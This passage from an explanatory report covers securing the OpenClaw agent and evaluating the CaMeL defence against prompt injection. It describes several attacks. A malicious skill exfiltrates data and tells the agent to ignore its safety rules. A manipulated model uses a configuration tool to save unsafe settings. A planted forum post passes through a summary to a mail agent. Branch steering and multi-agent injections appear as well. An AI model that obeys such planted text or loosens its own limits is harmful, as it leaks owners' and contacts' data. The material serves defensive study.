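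OpenClaw's guide for owners, *Security*, recommends deciding first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and last which model to use, because owners should assume that someone can manipulate the model. The guide describes most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". Most of the failures in *Agents of Chaos* fit this description.

### What version 2.0 does by default

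Version 2.0 came out in August 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists security, memory, skills and automations among the parts that changed. The table combines reports on the release with the guide as it stood in July, so an owner should recheck the July settings after upgrading.

| Setting | Default | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | 2.0 |
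| Stored secrets | In a local store, without encryption | 2.0 |
| Installation open to the network without a login | Setup stops before it changes anything | 2.0 |
| Incognito conversations | Off, so OpenClaw keeps transcripts | 2.0 |
| Private messages from unknown people | The agent ignores them until the owner approves a code | July |
| Commands on the owner's machine | The agent runs them without asking | July |
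| Quoted text and thread history from unapproved people | Reaches the model | July |
| Browser | A profile of its own, with private network addresses blocked | July |

The technology news site The Register criticized what the first two rows describe on 31 August. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of that article, the release added an unencrypted credential store and a sandbox for untrusted code that was left off.

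In documentation that predates the article, OpenClaw defends a related default, running commands without approval, as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). The reasoning is that a personal assistant has one trusted owner, who does not want to confirm every command. That is sensible for an agent that reads only what its owner types, but not for one that reads a public forum. The project's own guide warns that web pages and emails can carry hostile instructions even when only the owner can message the agent.

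The missing sandbox is the more serious of the two faults. Encryption would protect the keys if someone stole the disk or a backup. But the agent has to unlock a key to use it, and hostile code running with the agent's permissions could often do the same.

### A separate machine and separate accounts

The owner should keep OpenClaw off the computer that holds their tax returns and saved passwords. An old laptop or a small rented server is enough. In February 2026, Microsoft's security team similarly recommended a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, with accounts created only for the agent. A planted command that runs on such a machine can reach only what the owner has put there, so an attacker can steal and control less.

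A clean machine also helps limit costs. According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, setup now begins by scanning the machine for AI accounts and keys that already work. On the owner's main computer, the scan might find a key with no spending limit, but on a clean machine the owner has to supply a key and can create one with a hard cap.

The owner has to pay for and maintain a second computer. If that computer is at home, it shares a network with the owner's other devices. OpenClaw's browser refuses to open private network addresses by default, but a program the agent runs could still try to reach them. Putting the computer on the router's guest network usually prevents this.

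Separate accounts probably do more for privacy than the separate machine. The owner can create a new email address for the agent and have the main mailbox forward only messages from the club and ten friends. The agent then never sees bank letters, medical results or login codes from other services. It also misses messages from anyone new, and the owner has to keep the forwarding rule up to date. The agent still reads some private messages, and someone who takes over a friend's account can still write to it.

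### The sandbox

OpenClaw's sandbox runs the agent's tools in a container, normally through Docker, a program that isolates software from the rest of the machine. By default, tools in the container can access files only in their own workspace. The owner can add other folders, but OpenClaw blocks some that commonly hold cloud credentials and login keys.

An owner can easily think the sandbox is on when it is off, because filling in the container's settings does not turn it on. While the sandbox is off, the agent's commands normally run directly on the machine. OpenClaw's security audit command reports when the settings are filled in but the sandbox is off. The owner should also leave "elevated" mode off, because it runs commands outside the sandbox.

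A sandbox limits the files and programs that a hostile command can reach, but it does little to prevent misuse of tools the agent is supposed to use. If a planted instruction makes the agent forward a private letter through its normal mail tool, that doesn't break the sandbox's restrictions. The sandbox can also have flaws. GitLab's security advisories include an earlier OpenClaw flaw in which the server that controls the sandboxed browser started without requiring a login.

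With the sandbox on, the agent can no longer tidy the owner's documents or use other programs on the machine. The cycling assistant doesn't need to do either, so the main drawback of this restriction is the time it takes to set up.

### Allowlists for senders, sites and tools

When an unknown person messages the agent, OpenClaw sends them a code that expires after an hour, and the agent ignores their messages until the owner approves the code. An owner who is the agent's only user can instead set an allowlist that contains only themselves. That allowlist blocks direct requests like those that worked in *Agents of Chaos*, but it also prevents friends from asking the agent about Sunday's ride.

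The sender list controls who can start the agent, but other people's text can still reach the model. If the owner replies to a stranger in a group chat and mentions the agent, the model also receives the stranger's quoted message. Another setting can limit such text to approved senders. Neither setting covers the forum or the mailbox, because the agent fetches that text itself. Allowlists can also have bugs. GitLab lists one in which approval for private iMessage chats also counted as approval in groups.

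Restricting which sites the agent can contact makes it harder for the agent to reach an attacker's server. For files and images supplied by web address, OpenClaw accepts a list of permitted addresses. OpenClaw treats an empty list as no list, so deleting the last entry permits every address again. A firewall on the agent's machine is more reliable because it also covers programs the agent runs. It could permit only the forum, the chosen feeds, the owner's chat service, and the mail and model providers.

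The forum has to be on that list, so its hostile posts still reach the agent. A permitted site may also forward requests elsewhere, as Microsoft Teams did in EchoLeak. The list also stops the agent from following a link in a post to, say, a map of the new route.

The guide's strict starting configuration for tools allows messaging but denies commands, file access and automation. The owner can then add back only what the task needs. OpenClaw advises denying four tools to any agent that handles untrusted content. One changes OpenClaw's configuration, one schedules jobs that continue after the conversation ends, and two start or message other sessions. Without the scheduling tool, the owner has to set up schedules by hand.

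A flaw that OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.4.23 shows the danger of letting an agent change its own limits. According to OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, a manipulated model with access to the configuration tool could save unsafe settings that survived a restart. OpenClaw had kept a list of settings the model was not allowed to change, but the list omitted some settings added later. The fix replaced that list with a short list of settings the model may change.

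### Keys that can do little

A limit set inside OpenClaw holds only while OpenClaw works correctly. A limit on the key is safer because the service that issued the key enforces it. With a read-only key for the mailbox, the agent cannot send or delete mail even if an attacker controls it completely. The agent can still read everything in that mailbox, so a read-only key reduces the control risk more than the privacy risk.

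The owner may want the agent to write drafts but not send them. Gmail has no permission for this, since the one that lets a program create drafts also lets it send them. The cycling assistant could instead put its draft in the chat for the owner to copy into an email, which takes perhaps half a minute per message. The agent needs no key for the forum if it only reads public pages.

Keys that grant broad access have been especially risky in OpenClaw because of how it stored them. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* describes a single unencrypted file that held every key and that every skill could read. Auth0 argues that encrypting the file would not solve this, and that each tool should receive only the access it needs. Auth0 sells identity software, so it has an interest in that answer, but the argument is sound because a skill that checks the weather does not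 need the key to the mailbox.

The same caution applies to the browser. OpenClaw recommends turning off synchronisation and the password manager in the agent's separate profile.

### Skills from strangers

A skill can bypass much of this work, because the owner installs it voluntarily and the model treats its text as instructions. In January 2026, Cisco's AI security researchers tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on OpenClaw. Its instructions included a command that sent data to an outside server without notifying the user, and an injection meant to make the agent ignore its safety rules. Cisco's scanner reported nine problems, two of them critical. The skill had reached first place in the public skill registry through artificially inflated popularity, so its high ranking was not evidence of safety.

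Other malicious skills were part of a campaign known as ClawHavoc, which targeted the file of unencrypted keys. Auth0 reports that researchers first found 341 of these skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry, and that by February the count had passed 800, about a fifth of the registry.

When a fifth of ClawHub's skills were malicious, an owner who picked five at random would have had about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one malicious skill. People do not choose at random, and ClawHub has since started scanning uploads for malware, so the figure does not describe the registry today. A scanner may still miss a harmful instruction written in ordinary English.

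Vetting means reading the whole skill, including any code, and asking why it needs each command and web address. The owner should then keep that exact version in a folder the agent cannot change. OpenClaw reloads an edited skill on the agent's next turn, so a skill that was harmless when vetted can become harmful later. Plugins need even more care because they add code that runs inside OpenClaw's main program, and installing one can run code immediately.

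Reading a skill can't make it safe to use if it makes the agent fetch new instructions later, as Moltbook's did. The cycling assistant can probably do without downloaded skills. It would have fewer features, but its owner wouldn't have to vet any skills.

### Approval before sending or paying

The owner can have OpenClaw ask before it runs any command, or only before it runs commands not on an approved list. Each approval covers one exact request. The approval check cannot account for everything a program may load once it starts, so OpenClaw describes approvals as a guardrail for the owner's intent and recommends isolation where the owner needs a strong boundary.

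Anthropic's test with a dangerous command showed that people also approve too readily, and more so as a session goes on. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), the company found that new users of its coding agent approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent.

Some of that rise may have a cause other than fatigue. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. That can be reasonable in programming, where people can usually undo a bad edit, but it works less well for email, which the owner normally can't take back once it's sent.

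Asking the owner for permission less often should help. Anthropic reported in 2025 that, in its own use, a sandbox cut permission requests by 84 percent because the agent could act freely within fixed limits. The cycling assistant can read and summarise without asking. If it has permission to send or post, the owner should approve each message, and at three requests a day has time to read them. Each request should show the full text and the recipient's actual address, because a display name can mislead a person as easily as it misled Ash in *Agents of Chaos*.

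The agent doesn't need a bank card. It can report that the club fee is due, and the owner can pay it in a banking app. Without a card, the agent can't make an unwanted payment, although a forged invoice might still fool the owner.

### The Rule of Two

All these measures assume that the agent will sometimes follow a planted instruction, and an early audit supports that assumption. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, published by Chen and colleagues in February 2026, tested the agent on 34 cases in six categories of risk. Clawdbot is one of OpenClaw's earlier names. OpenClaw passed 57 percent of the prompt injection cases, but with only about six cases per category, one more pass or failure would have moved that figure by roughly 15 percentage points. Both OpenClaw and the leading models have changed since, so the figure is not an estimate for version 2.0.

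Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, is a way to design for such failures. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes input that an outsider could have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three properties, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or some other reliable check has to validate them. The third property makes the rule broader than the lethal trifecta.

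Willison objected that an agent with only two of the properties can still be dangerous. An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage without seeing private data, for example by posting spam or deleting a public page. Meta had marked that combination as "safe" in its diagram and later changed the label to "lower risk". The exception for supervised agents also protects less if the supervisor approves nearly everything.

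A single OpenClaw agent that handles both the forum and the mailbox would have all three properties. The owner can split the work between two agents, one to read the forum and feeds and another to handle mail.

| | Reads outsiders' text | Has private data | Can send or change things |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reader | Yes, from the forum and feeds | No | No, apart from fetching pages and reporting to the owner |
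| Mail agent with full access | Yes, from incoming mail | Yes | Yes |
| Mail agent with a read-only key | Yes, from incoming mail | Yes | No, the owner sends |

The split alone does not satisfy the rule, because a mail agent with full access still has all three properties. It never sees the forum, but outsiders can also write emails. The read-only key removes the third property, provided the owner's chat app does not load images or link previews from the agent's answers. Loading them is how data leaked in EchoLeak and SalesBleed.

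OpenClaw can run both agents in one installation, each with its own sandbox and list of tools. By default, each agent gets a separate container. The owner should not choose the "shared" option, and should deny both agents the tools for reading or messaging other sessions. Two installations under separate user accounts on the machine would separate the agents more strongly, and OpenClaw recommends this wherever the people involved do not trust one another. This setup needs more upkeep, and the owner has to carry information between the agents.

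United Nations University uses a related design for its staff. Each workspace has an isolated browser, and a two-agent safety layer is meant to keep injected instructions away from API keys and other secrets.

### When the summary carries the instruction

The owner may get tired of relaying information between the two agents and let the reader agent send its summaries straight to the mail agent. OpenClaw's guide suggests having a reader agent summarise untrusted content and pass the summary to the main agent.

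Suppose a stranger posts that the ride organiser needs every rider's home address and emergency contact by Friday, and gives an email address for replies. The reader is working correctly when it includes this request in its summary, because the request looks like important news about the ride. The mail agent receives the summary, searches the mailbox for the friends' details and, if it has permission to send, emails them to the stranger.

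The summary may be more persuasive than the post. OpenClaw marks fetched pages as outside content, but another agent's summary may arrive without those markers. Ye and colleagues found that an injection works more often when the model mistakes it for the user's text, and a tidy summary from a helper is easier to mistake for the user's text than a post from an unknown account.

Under the Rule of Two, the mail agent is therefore still processing untrusted input, even though it never opens the forum. There are three ways to deal with this, and each gives up something:

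- **The owner reads the summary and decides what to pass on.** This blocks the automatic route but depends on the owner spotting a false request.
- **The mail agent keeps its read-only key.** It may draft a reply with the addresses in it, but it cannot send the reply.
- **The reader fills in a fixed form.** An ordinary program checks the form and rejects anything else.

The form could have three fields for the Sunday ride: whether the plan has changed, a start time on the hour or half hour, and one of five usual meeting places. That allows 2 × 48 × 5 = 480 possible reports, none of which can contain a request for an address. A stranger could still get the reader to report the wrong time, and the friends might wait at an empty car park. The reader also could not report anything the form has no field for, such as a closed road. CaMeL applies the same idea more generally by using program code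 to control what untrusted text can influence.

For this owner, the read-only key is the best of the three because it works even if the other two fail. The form is worth adding if the agents exchange information every day.

### Logs and how to revoke access

Logs help the owner find out what happened after a loss, though they do not prevent one. OpenClaw keeps transcripts by default, and version 2.0 moved them into a database. Incognito mode skips the normal transcript, so the owner should leave it off for an agent that reads a feed. A copy of the transcripts on another machine is also useful, because an agent with full access to its own computer could alter the originals.

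The logs create a new privacy risk because they contain much of the mail the agent has read. Help Net Security notes that version 2.0 also stores part of a transcript unencrypted in the browser profile so that the program starts faster. OpenClaw can mask sensitive values in its logs, and the audit command can switch that setting back on. Deleting old transcripts limits what a thief could find but leaves less evidence for a later investigation.

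If the agent does something wrong, the owner should stop OpenClaw first and then cancel its keys at the services that issued them. Deleting a key from the agent's machine does not help if an attacker has already copied it. OpenClaw's newer documentation has a page for such incidents, which covers containing the damage, replacing credentials, auditing the system and collecting evidence. For this owner, that comes to the following:

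1. Stop the program and disconnect the machine from the network.
2. Cancel the agent's access in the settings of the mail account, the model account and every other connected service.
3. Save the logs before deleting anything.
4. Check the memory files, HEARTBEAT.md, scheduled jobs and skills for lines the owner did not write.
5. Replace OpenClaw's own access token, restart the program and confirm that the old token no longer works.
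6. Start a new session, or reinstall everything if a hostile program may have run.

Separate accounts make this much quicker, because the owner can close the agent's mail address without losing their own. Revoking access does not bring back emails the agent has sent or data a stranger has copied. The owner may have to warn friends whose messages were in the mailbox.

### What the model service can see

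None of these settings controls the company that runs the model, which receives every email the agent reads, even in incognito mode. Several companies may be involved, since many owners use a router, a service that passes requests to whichever provider offers the chosen model.

In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, HD Moore (2026), chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, tested what happens to prompts on their way to a model. From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained secrets that existed nowhere else, such as a unique web link or a working AWS key to an empty account. If anyone opened the link or tried the key, the team knew that someone had read the prompt and which model, router and privacy setting it had used.

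Attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, and none knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, in late October, the attackers took every request the team sent to one provider during a few short periods, including about 200 AWS keys. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that some of these keys were in requests the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore concludes that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. A provider's promise to delete prompts after processing would not protect against this kind of theft.

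Some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches came with such a promise, known as Zero Data Retention. Constantin (2026) notes in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the providers were also handling real customers' requests, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On a marketplace for access to AI models, some sellers offered the lowest price and recorded the prompts they received. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. A router also sent some of its traffic to this marketplace, and its customers were not told.

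A Chinese AI laboratory, which Moore does not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or retention. Someone posted one link in a workplace chat 24 days after the team sent it, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it on computers and phones. According to the German blog post *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax admitted on 24 November that an internal security system had been opening links from forwarded requests, including some marked for zero retention. MiniMax has switched the system off and says it found no evidence that prompts reached third parties. If MiniMax is the laboratory in Moore's account, an automatic security check does not explain why people opened a link more than three weeks after it was sent.

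The router OpenRouter responded on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), announcing that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the entry points for particular models at particular providers. Some of these removals were precautionary, and the tests found no breach of OpenRouter itself. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, so they may or may not be the three in Moore's report.

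The test does not show how likely any one prompt is to leak. The 200 keys in the largest theft are about 0.01 percent of two million prompts, but a customer of that provider lost everything sent during those periods, so the choice of provider matters more than the average leak rate.

Moore recommends running the model on one's own hardware if that is affordable, and otherwise buying access directly from the company that makes it. Customers who use a router should choose the providers behind it themselves and avoid marketplaces of resellers. Moore also suggests planting fake credentials and treating any use of them as a break-in. The cycling club member could easily put a fake credential in the agent's mailbox.

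Running a model at home conflicts with OpenClaw's advice to use the strongest available model for any agent with tools, because few owners can run such a model themselves. OpenClaw warns that smaller models are easier to manipulate. Splitting the work between two agents helps. The reader agent can use a cheap provider because it has no private data to expose, although a weak model makes a misleading summary more likely. The mail agent should use a strong model bought directly from its maker, which costs more and still requires the owner to trust one company.

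### Official advice and restrictions

Government agencies have mostly told people to keep such agents away from important data. The Dutch data protection authority warned in February 2026 against using OpenClaw and similar experimental agents on systems that hold sensitive or confidential information, such as access codes, financial records or identity documents. Australia's ASD and its partner agencies likewise recommend starting with low-risk tasks.

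China went further in March 2026, when its national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, warned that OpenClaw had weak default security settings. It listed the main dangers as prompt injection, accidental deletion, malicious skills and software flaws. It advised users to isolate the program in a container, keep its control port off the public internet, avoid storing keys in plain text, and install skills only from trusted sources, with automatic updates turned off. These steps largely match the ones above.

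Bloomberg reported the same month that Chinese authorities had told government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers. This was not a national ban, and around the same time the Longgang district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies for businesses that build on OpenClaw.

The Dutch advice is stricter than the set-up described here. A typical personal mailbox contains passport scans, password resets and bank statements, so an owner who followed the advice would run the reader without the mail agent, unless the forwarding rule kept all such messages away from that agent.

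## CaMeL: fixing the agent's plan before it reads untrusted content

An owner who splits an agent in two by hand must decide what may pass between the halves. CaMeL builds a stricter split into a single agent and leaves most of those decisions to software. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published the design in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model plans the whole task before the agent reads any untrusted content. A second model reads that content but cannot act. An ordinary program carries out the plan and checks each action.

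### The dual-model proposal

CaMeL builds on the design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). A privileged model reads the owner's request and can use tools, but never reads text from outsiders. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store it under label A, then requests a summary of A. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary under label B. At the privileged model's request, the controller then shows B to the owner. The privileged model handles only the labels and never reads the email or the summary, so an instruction hidden in the email cannot reach a model that could act on it.

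Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and it fails if a programming mistake passes outside text to the privileged model.

Debenedetti and colleagues found a further weakness. The quarantined model cannot call a tool, but its answers can become a tool's inputs. If the plan is to look up Bob's address and email him a document, a planted instruction can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The agent then follows the plan but sends the document to the attacker.

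A program's control flow is the choice and order of its actions, and its data flow is the movement of values between those actions. Willison's design protects the control flow, and CaMeL adds checks on the data flow.

### Sending Bob his document

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the CaMeL paper's main example. The owner asks the agent to send Bob the document Bob had requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

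The privileged model sees this request and a description of each tool, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. In plain words, the program has five steps:

| Step | What the program does | What someone who can edit the notes could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches the latest meeting notes | The text of the notes |
| 2 | Has the quarantined model find the document's name | The name |
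| 3 | Has the quarantined model find Bob's address | The address |
| 4 | Fetches the document with that name | Which document it is |
| 5 | Emails the document to the address | Both the document and the recipient |

CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, attaches tags called capabilities to every value. These tags record where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). The address from step 3 came from the notes, so its tag marks it as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call based on the inputs and their tags.

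Suppose the email policy allows a file to be sent only to people who already have access to it, and Bob has access to the document he asked for. Someone at the meeting edits the notes.

- **They add an instruction to forward the owner's whole mailbox to them.** The program has no step that does this, and the quarantined model has no mail tool, so nothing happens.
- **They replace Bob's address with their own.** The first four steps run normally. Before step 5, the interpreter finds that the new recipient may not read the document and blocks the email or asks the owner.
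- **They replace the document's name with that of a salary list.** The recipient is correct, but Bob may not read the salary list, so the same check stops the email.
- **They name a different document that Bob may read.** The email passes the check, and Bob receives the wrong file.

The policy does not detect lies, so the last change gets through. A policy that accepted only trusted addresses would also block this task when the notes are genuine, because Bob's real address comes from the notes too. Willison suggests letting known contacts through and asking the owner about the rest.

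Tags can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example from a related system. An agent answering Alex's email reads a message from Priya that contains sales figures and another message from Marco. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's message, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Since only Alex may read both, the software will not send Marco a reply based on both messages without asking first.

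CaMeL also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a small model on the owner's computer could do it. The company that runs the planning model would then receive the request but not the notes, so thefts like those Moore found at model providers would not expose the notes.

### The AgentDojo results

The team tested CaMeL on the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. The attacks hide instructions in material the agent will read, for example to send money to the attacker's account. The first version paired tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases, and later versions have more. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the owner's task and whether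 the attack succeeded, because the injection might also mislead a language model acting as judge.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's published results for two models. The overall shares below are weighted by the number of attacks in each part.

| Tasks solved with CaMeL | OpenAI o4-mini-high | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 81.4% | 53.8% |
| Travel | 74.3% | 1.4% |
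| Slack | 68.6% | 48.6% |
| Banking | 62.5% | 52.8% |
| Overall | About 76% | About 45% |
| Successful attacks | 1 of 963 | 0 of 963 |

These shares seem to come from runs with an attack present, since 1.4 percent is too small to be a share of 20 travel tasks. The shares vary so much because the privileged model has to write a working program without seeing the data.

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o with their own runs of an undefended agent. With no attack present, the undefended agent solved 83.0 percent of tasks and CaMeL solved 53.6 percent. Under attack, the undefended agent solved 50.0 percent and did what the attacker wanted 57.7 percent of the time, while CaMeL solved 54.5 percent and no attack succeeded. Different teams ran the two sets of tests, so small differences mean little.

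CaMeL's original evaluation counted two attacks as successful, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). In one, the owner asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. Debenedetti and colleagues consider this outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop, because the owner told the agent to trust the file. An owner could still lose money this way. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark wrongly counted the attacker's quoted text as a successful attack.

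CaMeL also costs more to run. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the median task used 2.82 times the normal input tokens and 2.73 times the normal output tokens. A task that normally costs 5 cents would therefore cost about 14 cents.

### What the policies cost

Fixing the plan stops most attacks even without policies. Garby and colleagues examined the 144 pairs of tasks and attacks in AgentDojo's banking part. In 97 of them, the attacker needed an action that the owner's task would never include, so a fixed plan should be enough. The other 47 relied on an action that might already be in the plan, such as a payment.

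They then ran CaMeL with its policies off and on.

| Model and policies | Tasks solved, no attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the number of tasks solved by almost half. The exact shares are uncertain because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times, but the drop was large for both models. Many banking tasks require the agent to act on something it has read, and the policies restrict such actions.

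Other teams also found that CaMeL often fails to finish tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that none of 629 attack attempts succeeded against CaMeL, but it solved only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) counted 5,581 runs in which CaMeL blocked the attack but did not finish the owner's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent had made at most two tool calls. An agent that stops early is hard to attack, so a low attack success rate can partly reflect a broken agent. Both teams were promoting their own defences and had to adapt CaMeL to their set-ups, so their figures may understate its performance.

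Stronger models lose less performance when they have to plan before seeing any tool results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks, with CaMeL's security policies turned off. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The team first had to describe the format of every tool's output, because the privileged model cannot see a result before writing code to handle it.

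### What exactly is guaranteed

CaMeL guarantees that the plan depends only on the owner's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Text read later can affect which of the plan's branches the agent follows but cannot add a new one. CaMeL also guarantees that no tool call runs if its inputs violate a policy.

Both guarantees depend on CaMeL's trusted inputs being safe. An owner who pastes a stranger's message into the request gives that stranger a way to influence the privileged model. A hostile tool server, like the one in *Beyond Max Tokens*, supplies its own tool descriptions, so an owner has to vet these before CaMeL uses them.

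The interpreter also has to track values correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it doesn't. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a public marker to "rich", changes it if the bank balance is low, and sends an email if the marker is still "rich". When the balance is high, the line that changes the marker never runs, so the marker keeps its public tag even though it now reveals that the balance is high. An outsider cannot make the privileged model write such a program, so this flaw seems more likely to cause an accidental leak than a theft. Garby and colleagues built a replacement interpreter and verified with a proof-checking program that it has no leaks of this kind.

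Even a perfect interpreter would leave an outsider several ways to cause trouble.

If a forum post falsely says that Sunday's ride is off, the quarantined model will pass that on, and the owner may stay at home. Willison warned in 2023 that a summary could also persuade the owner to copy private data and paste it into an attacker's website.

**Choosing a branch.** Suppose the cycling assistant plans to email the friends if the ride has moved. The same stranger can trigger that email with a false post but can't change who receives it. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and put a fake cookie notice inside an advert. The plan already included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advert and went to the attacker's site.

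CaMeL's policies can be missing or bad. Someone has to decide who may read each file and which actions need approval. Willison, who has worked on web security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies. If they are too strict, the agent keeps asking for permission, and the owner may start approving everything.

*CapLite* (Nakayama, 2026) avoids most of this work by deriving the rules from the tools' descriptions. It allows an action that changes something only if the owner's request states whom or what the action affects. No attack succeeded in 13,935 tests. CapLite solved only 29 percent of tasks, a share similar to CaMeL's, but used 18 percent as many tokens. Most of the models tested were small. CapLite would also refuse to send Bob his document unless the owner typed Bob's address into the request.

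An agent that uses CaMeL still needs a spending cap. CaMeL's version of Python excludes open-ended loops, but a program can repeat a step for every item in a list. If the plan is to summarise each new forum post, a stranger who publishes 5,000 posts can make the agent's owner pay for 5,000 summaries without breaking any rule about data.

A policy that stops a task late can also waste money. In the Bob example, the agent has already run two paid extractions when the interpreter rejects the address. Nikolaou and colleagues check the program before it runs. If the check finds a problem, such as a missing approval step, they send the program back to the privileged model for repair. The check cannot catch problems that depend on the data, such as an address that turns out to belong to a stranger.

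### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

CaMeL suits tasks that the privileged model can plan in advance. It works poorly for requests like "read this email and do what it asks", because the steps are in the email. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks similarly takes its instructions from a file. With policies off, the privileged model wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file named. The program ran as planned, but the plan itself gave control to whoever had written the file, and two of the attacks in Garby's tests succeeded this way.

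Agents that use a screen have a similar problem, since they normally look at the page after every click. Foerster and colleagues had the privileged model write a plan that covered everything that might appear. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches in AgentDojo, and about half of each plan was for situations that did not occur. The adapted agents kept at most 57 percent of the leading models' usual performance.

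Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft developed FIDES, a more flexible design that plans one step at a time and, like CaMeL, tracks where data came from. In Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), an agent reads a public bug report with a hidden instruction to post the project's passwords as a comment. In one version of the set-up, the main model reads the instruction and may even act on it and open the password file. The software blocks the comment because it labels the file's contents as private and the tool for posting comments accepts only public information.

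The agent can therefore respond to what it reads, but once it reads untrusted content, such as a bug report, the rest of the session counts as untrusted and every sensitive action needs approval. The protection can also fail if a developer forgets to label a tool, because the software treats unlabeled tools as trusted and public.

### Passing work to another agent

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a main agent to message a coworker, Julie, on Slack with a summary of job applicants. One helper agent read the applicants' database, where the team had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The main agent included the database text in its request to a second helper, whose job was to send messages. That helper treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned two messages, one to Julie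 and one to the attacker.

All three agents ran CaMeL, and each followed its own plan. The same problem arises if OpenClaw's reader agent passes a mail agent a summary that looks trusted.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed it by sending instructions and data separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains tool output. Across 949 attacks on each of five models, an average of 12.9 percent succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the fix. The share of professional tasks solved fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average with the fix.

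### Is a limited guarantee better than good odds?

Willison's main argument for CaMeL is that it avoids a weakness he sees in filters, which an attacker can keep testing until something gets through. CaMeL's first guarantee holds however many wordings an attacker tries, because the attacker's text never reaches the model that makes the plan.

The alternatives let the agent complete more tasks. *Kairos* (2026) reports that its defence solved 85.1 percent of ordinary tasks and cut the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 percent, while CaMeL solved fewer than half of the tasks. If each attack independently had a 2.7 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is about 94 percent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a simple filter, in which a model removes suspicious instructions from tool results. It solved 74 percent of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo and stopped every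 attack. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak, because such a simple defence stopped them all.

The best new models weaken the practical case for CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill's test with no added defence, so CaMeL could only make it less useful in that test. However, those attacks were not tailored to the model. CaMeL's value therefore lies mostly in protecting against attacks that nobody has tried yet, and a benchmark cannot measure that protection.

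The guarantee is probably worth the lost tasks for an agent that can move money or read a whole mailbox, but there is little to protect if the agent can only summarise public news. An owner whose agent fails at more than half its tasks will also be tempted to turn CaMeL off, which removes the guarantee.

### What an owner can use today

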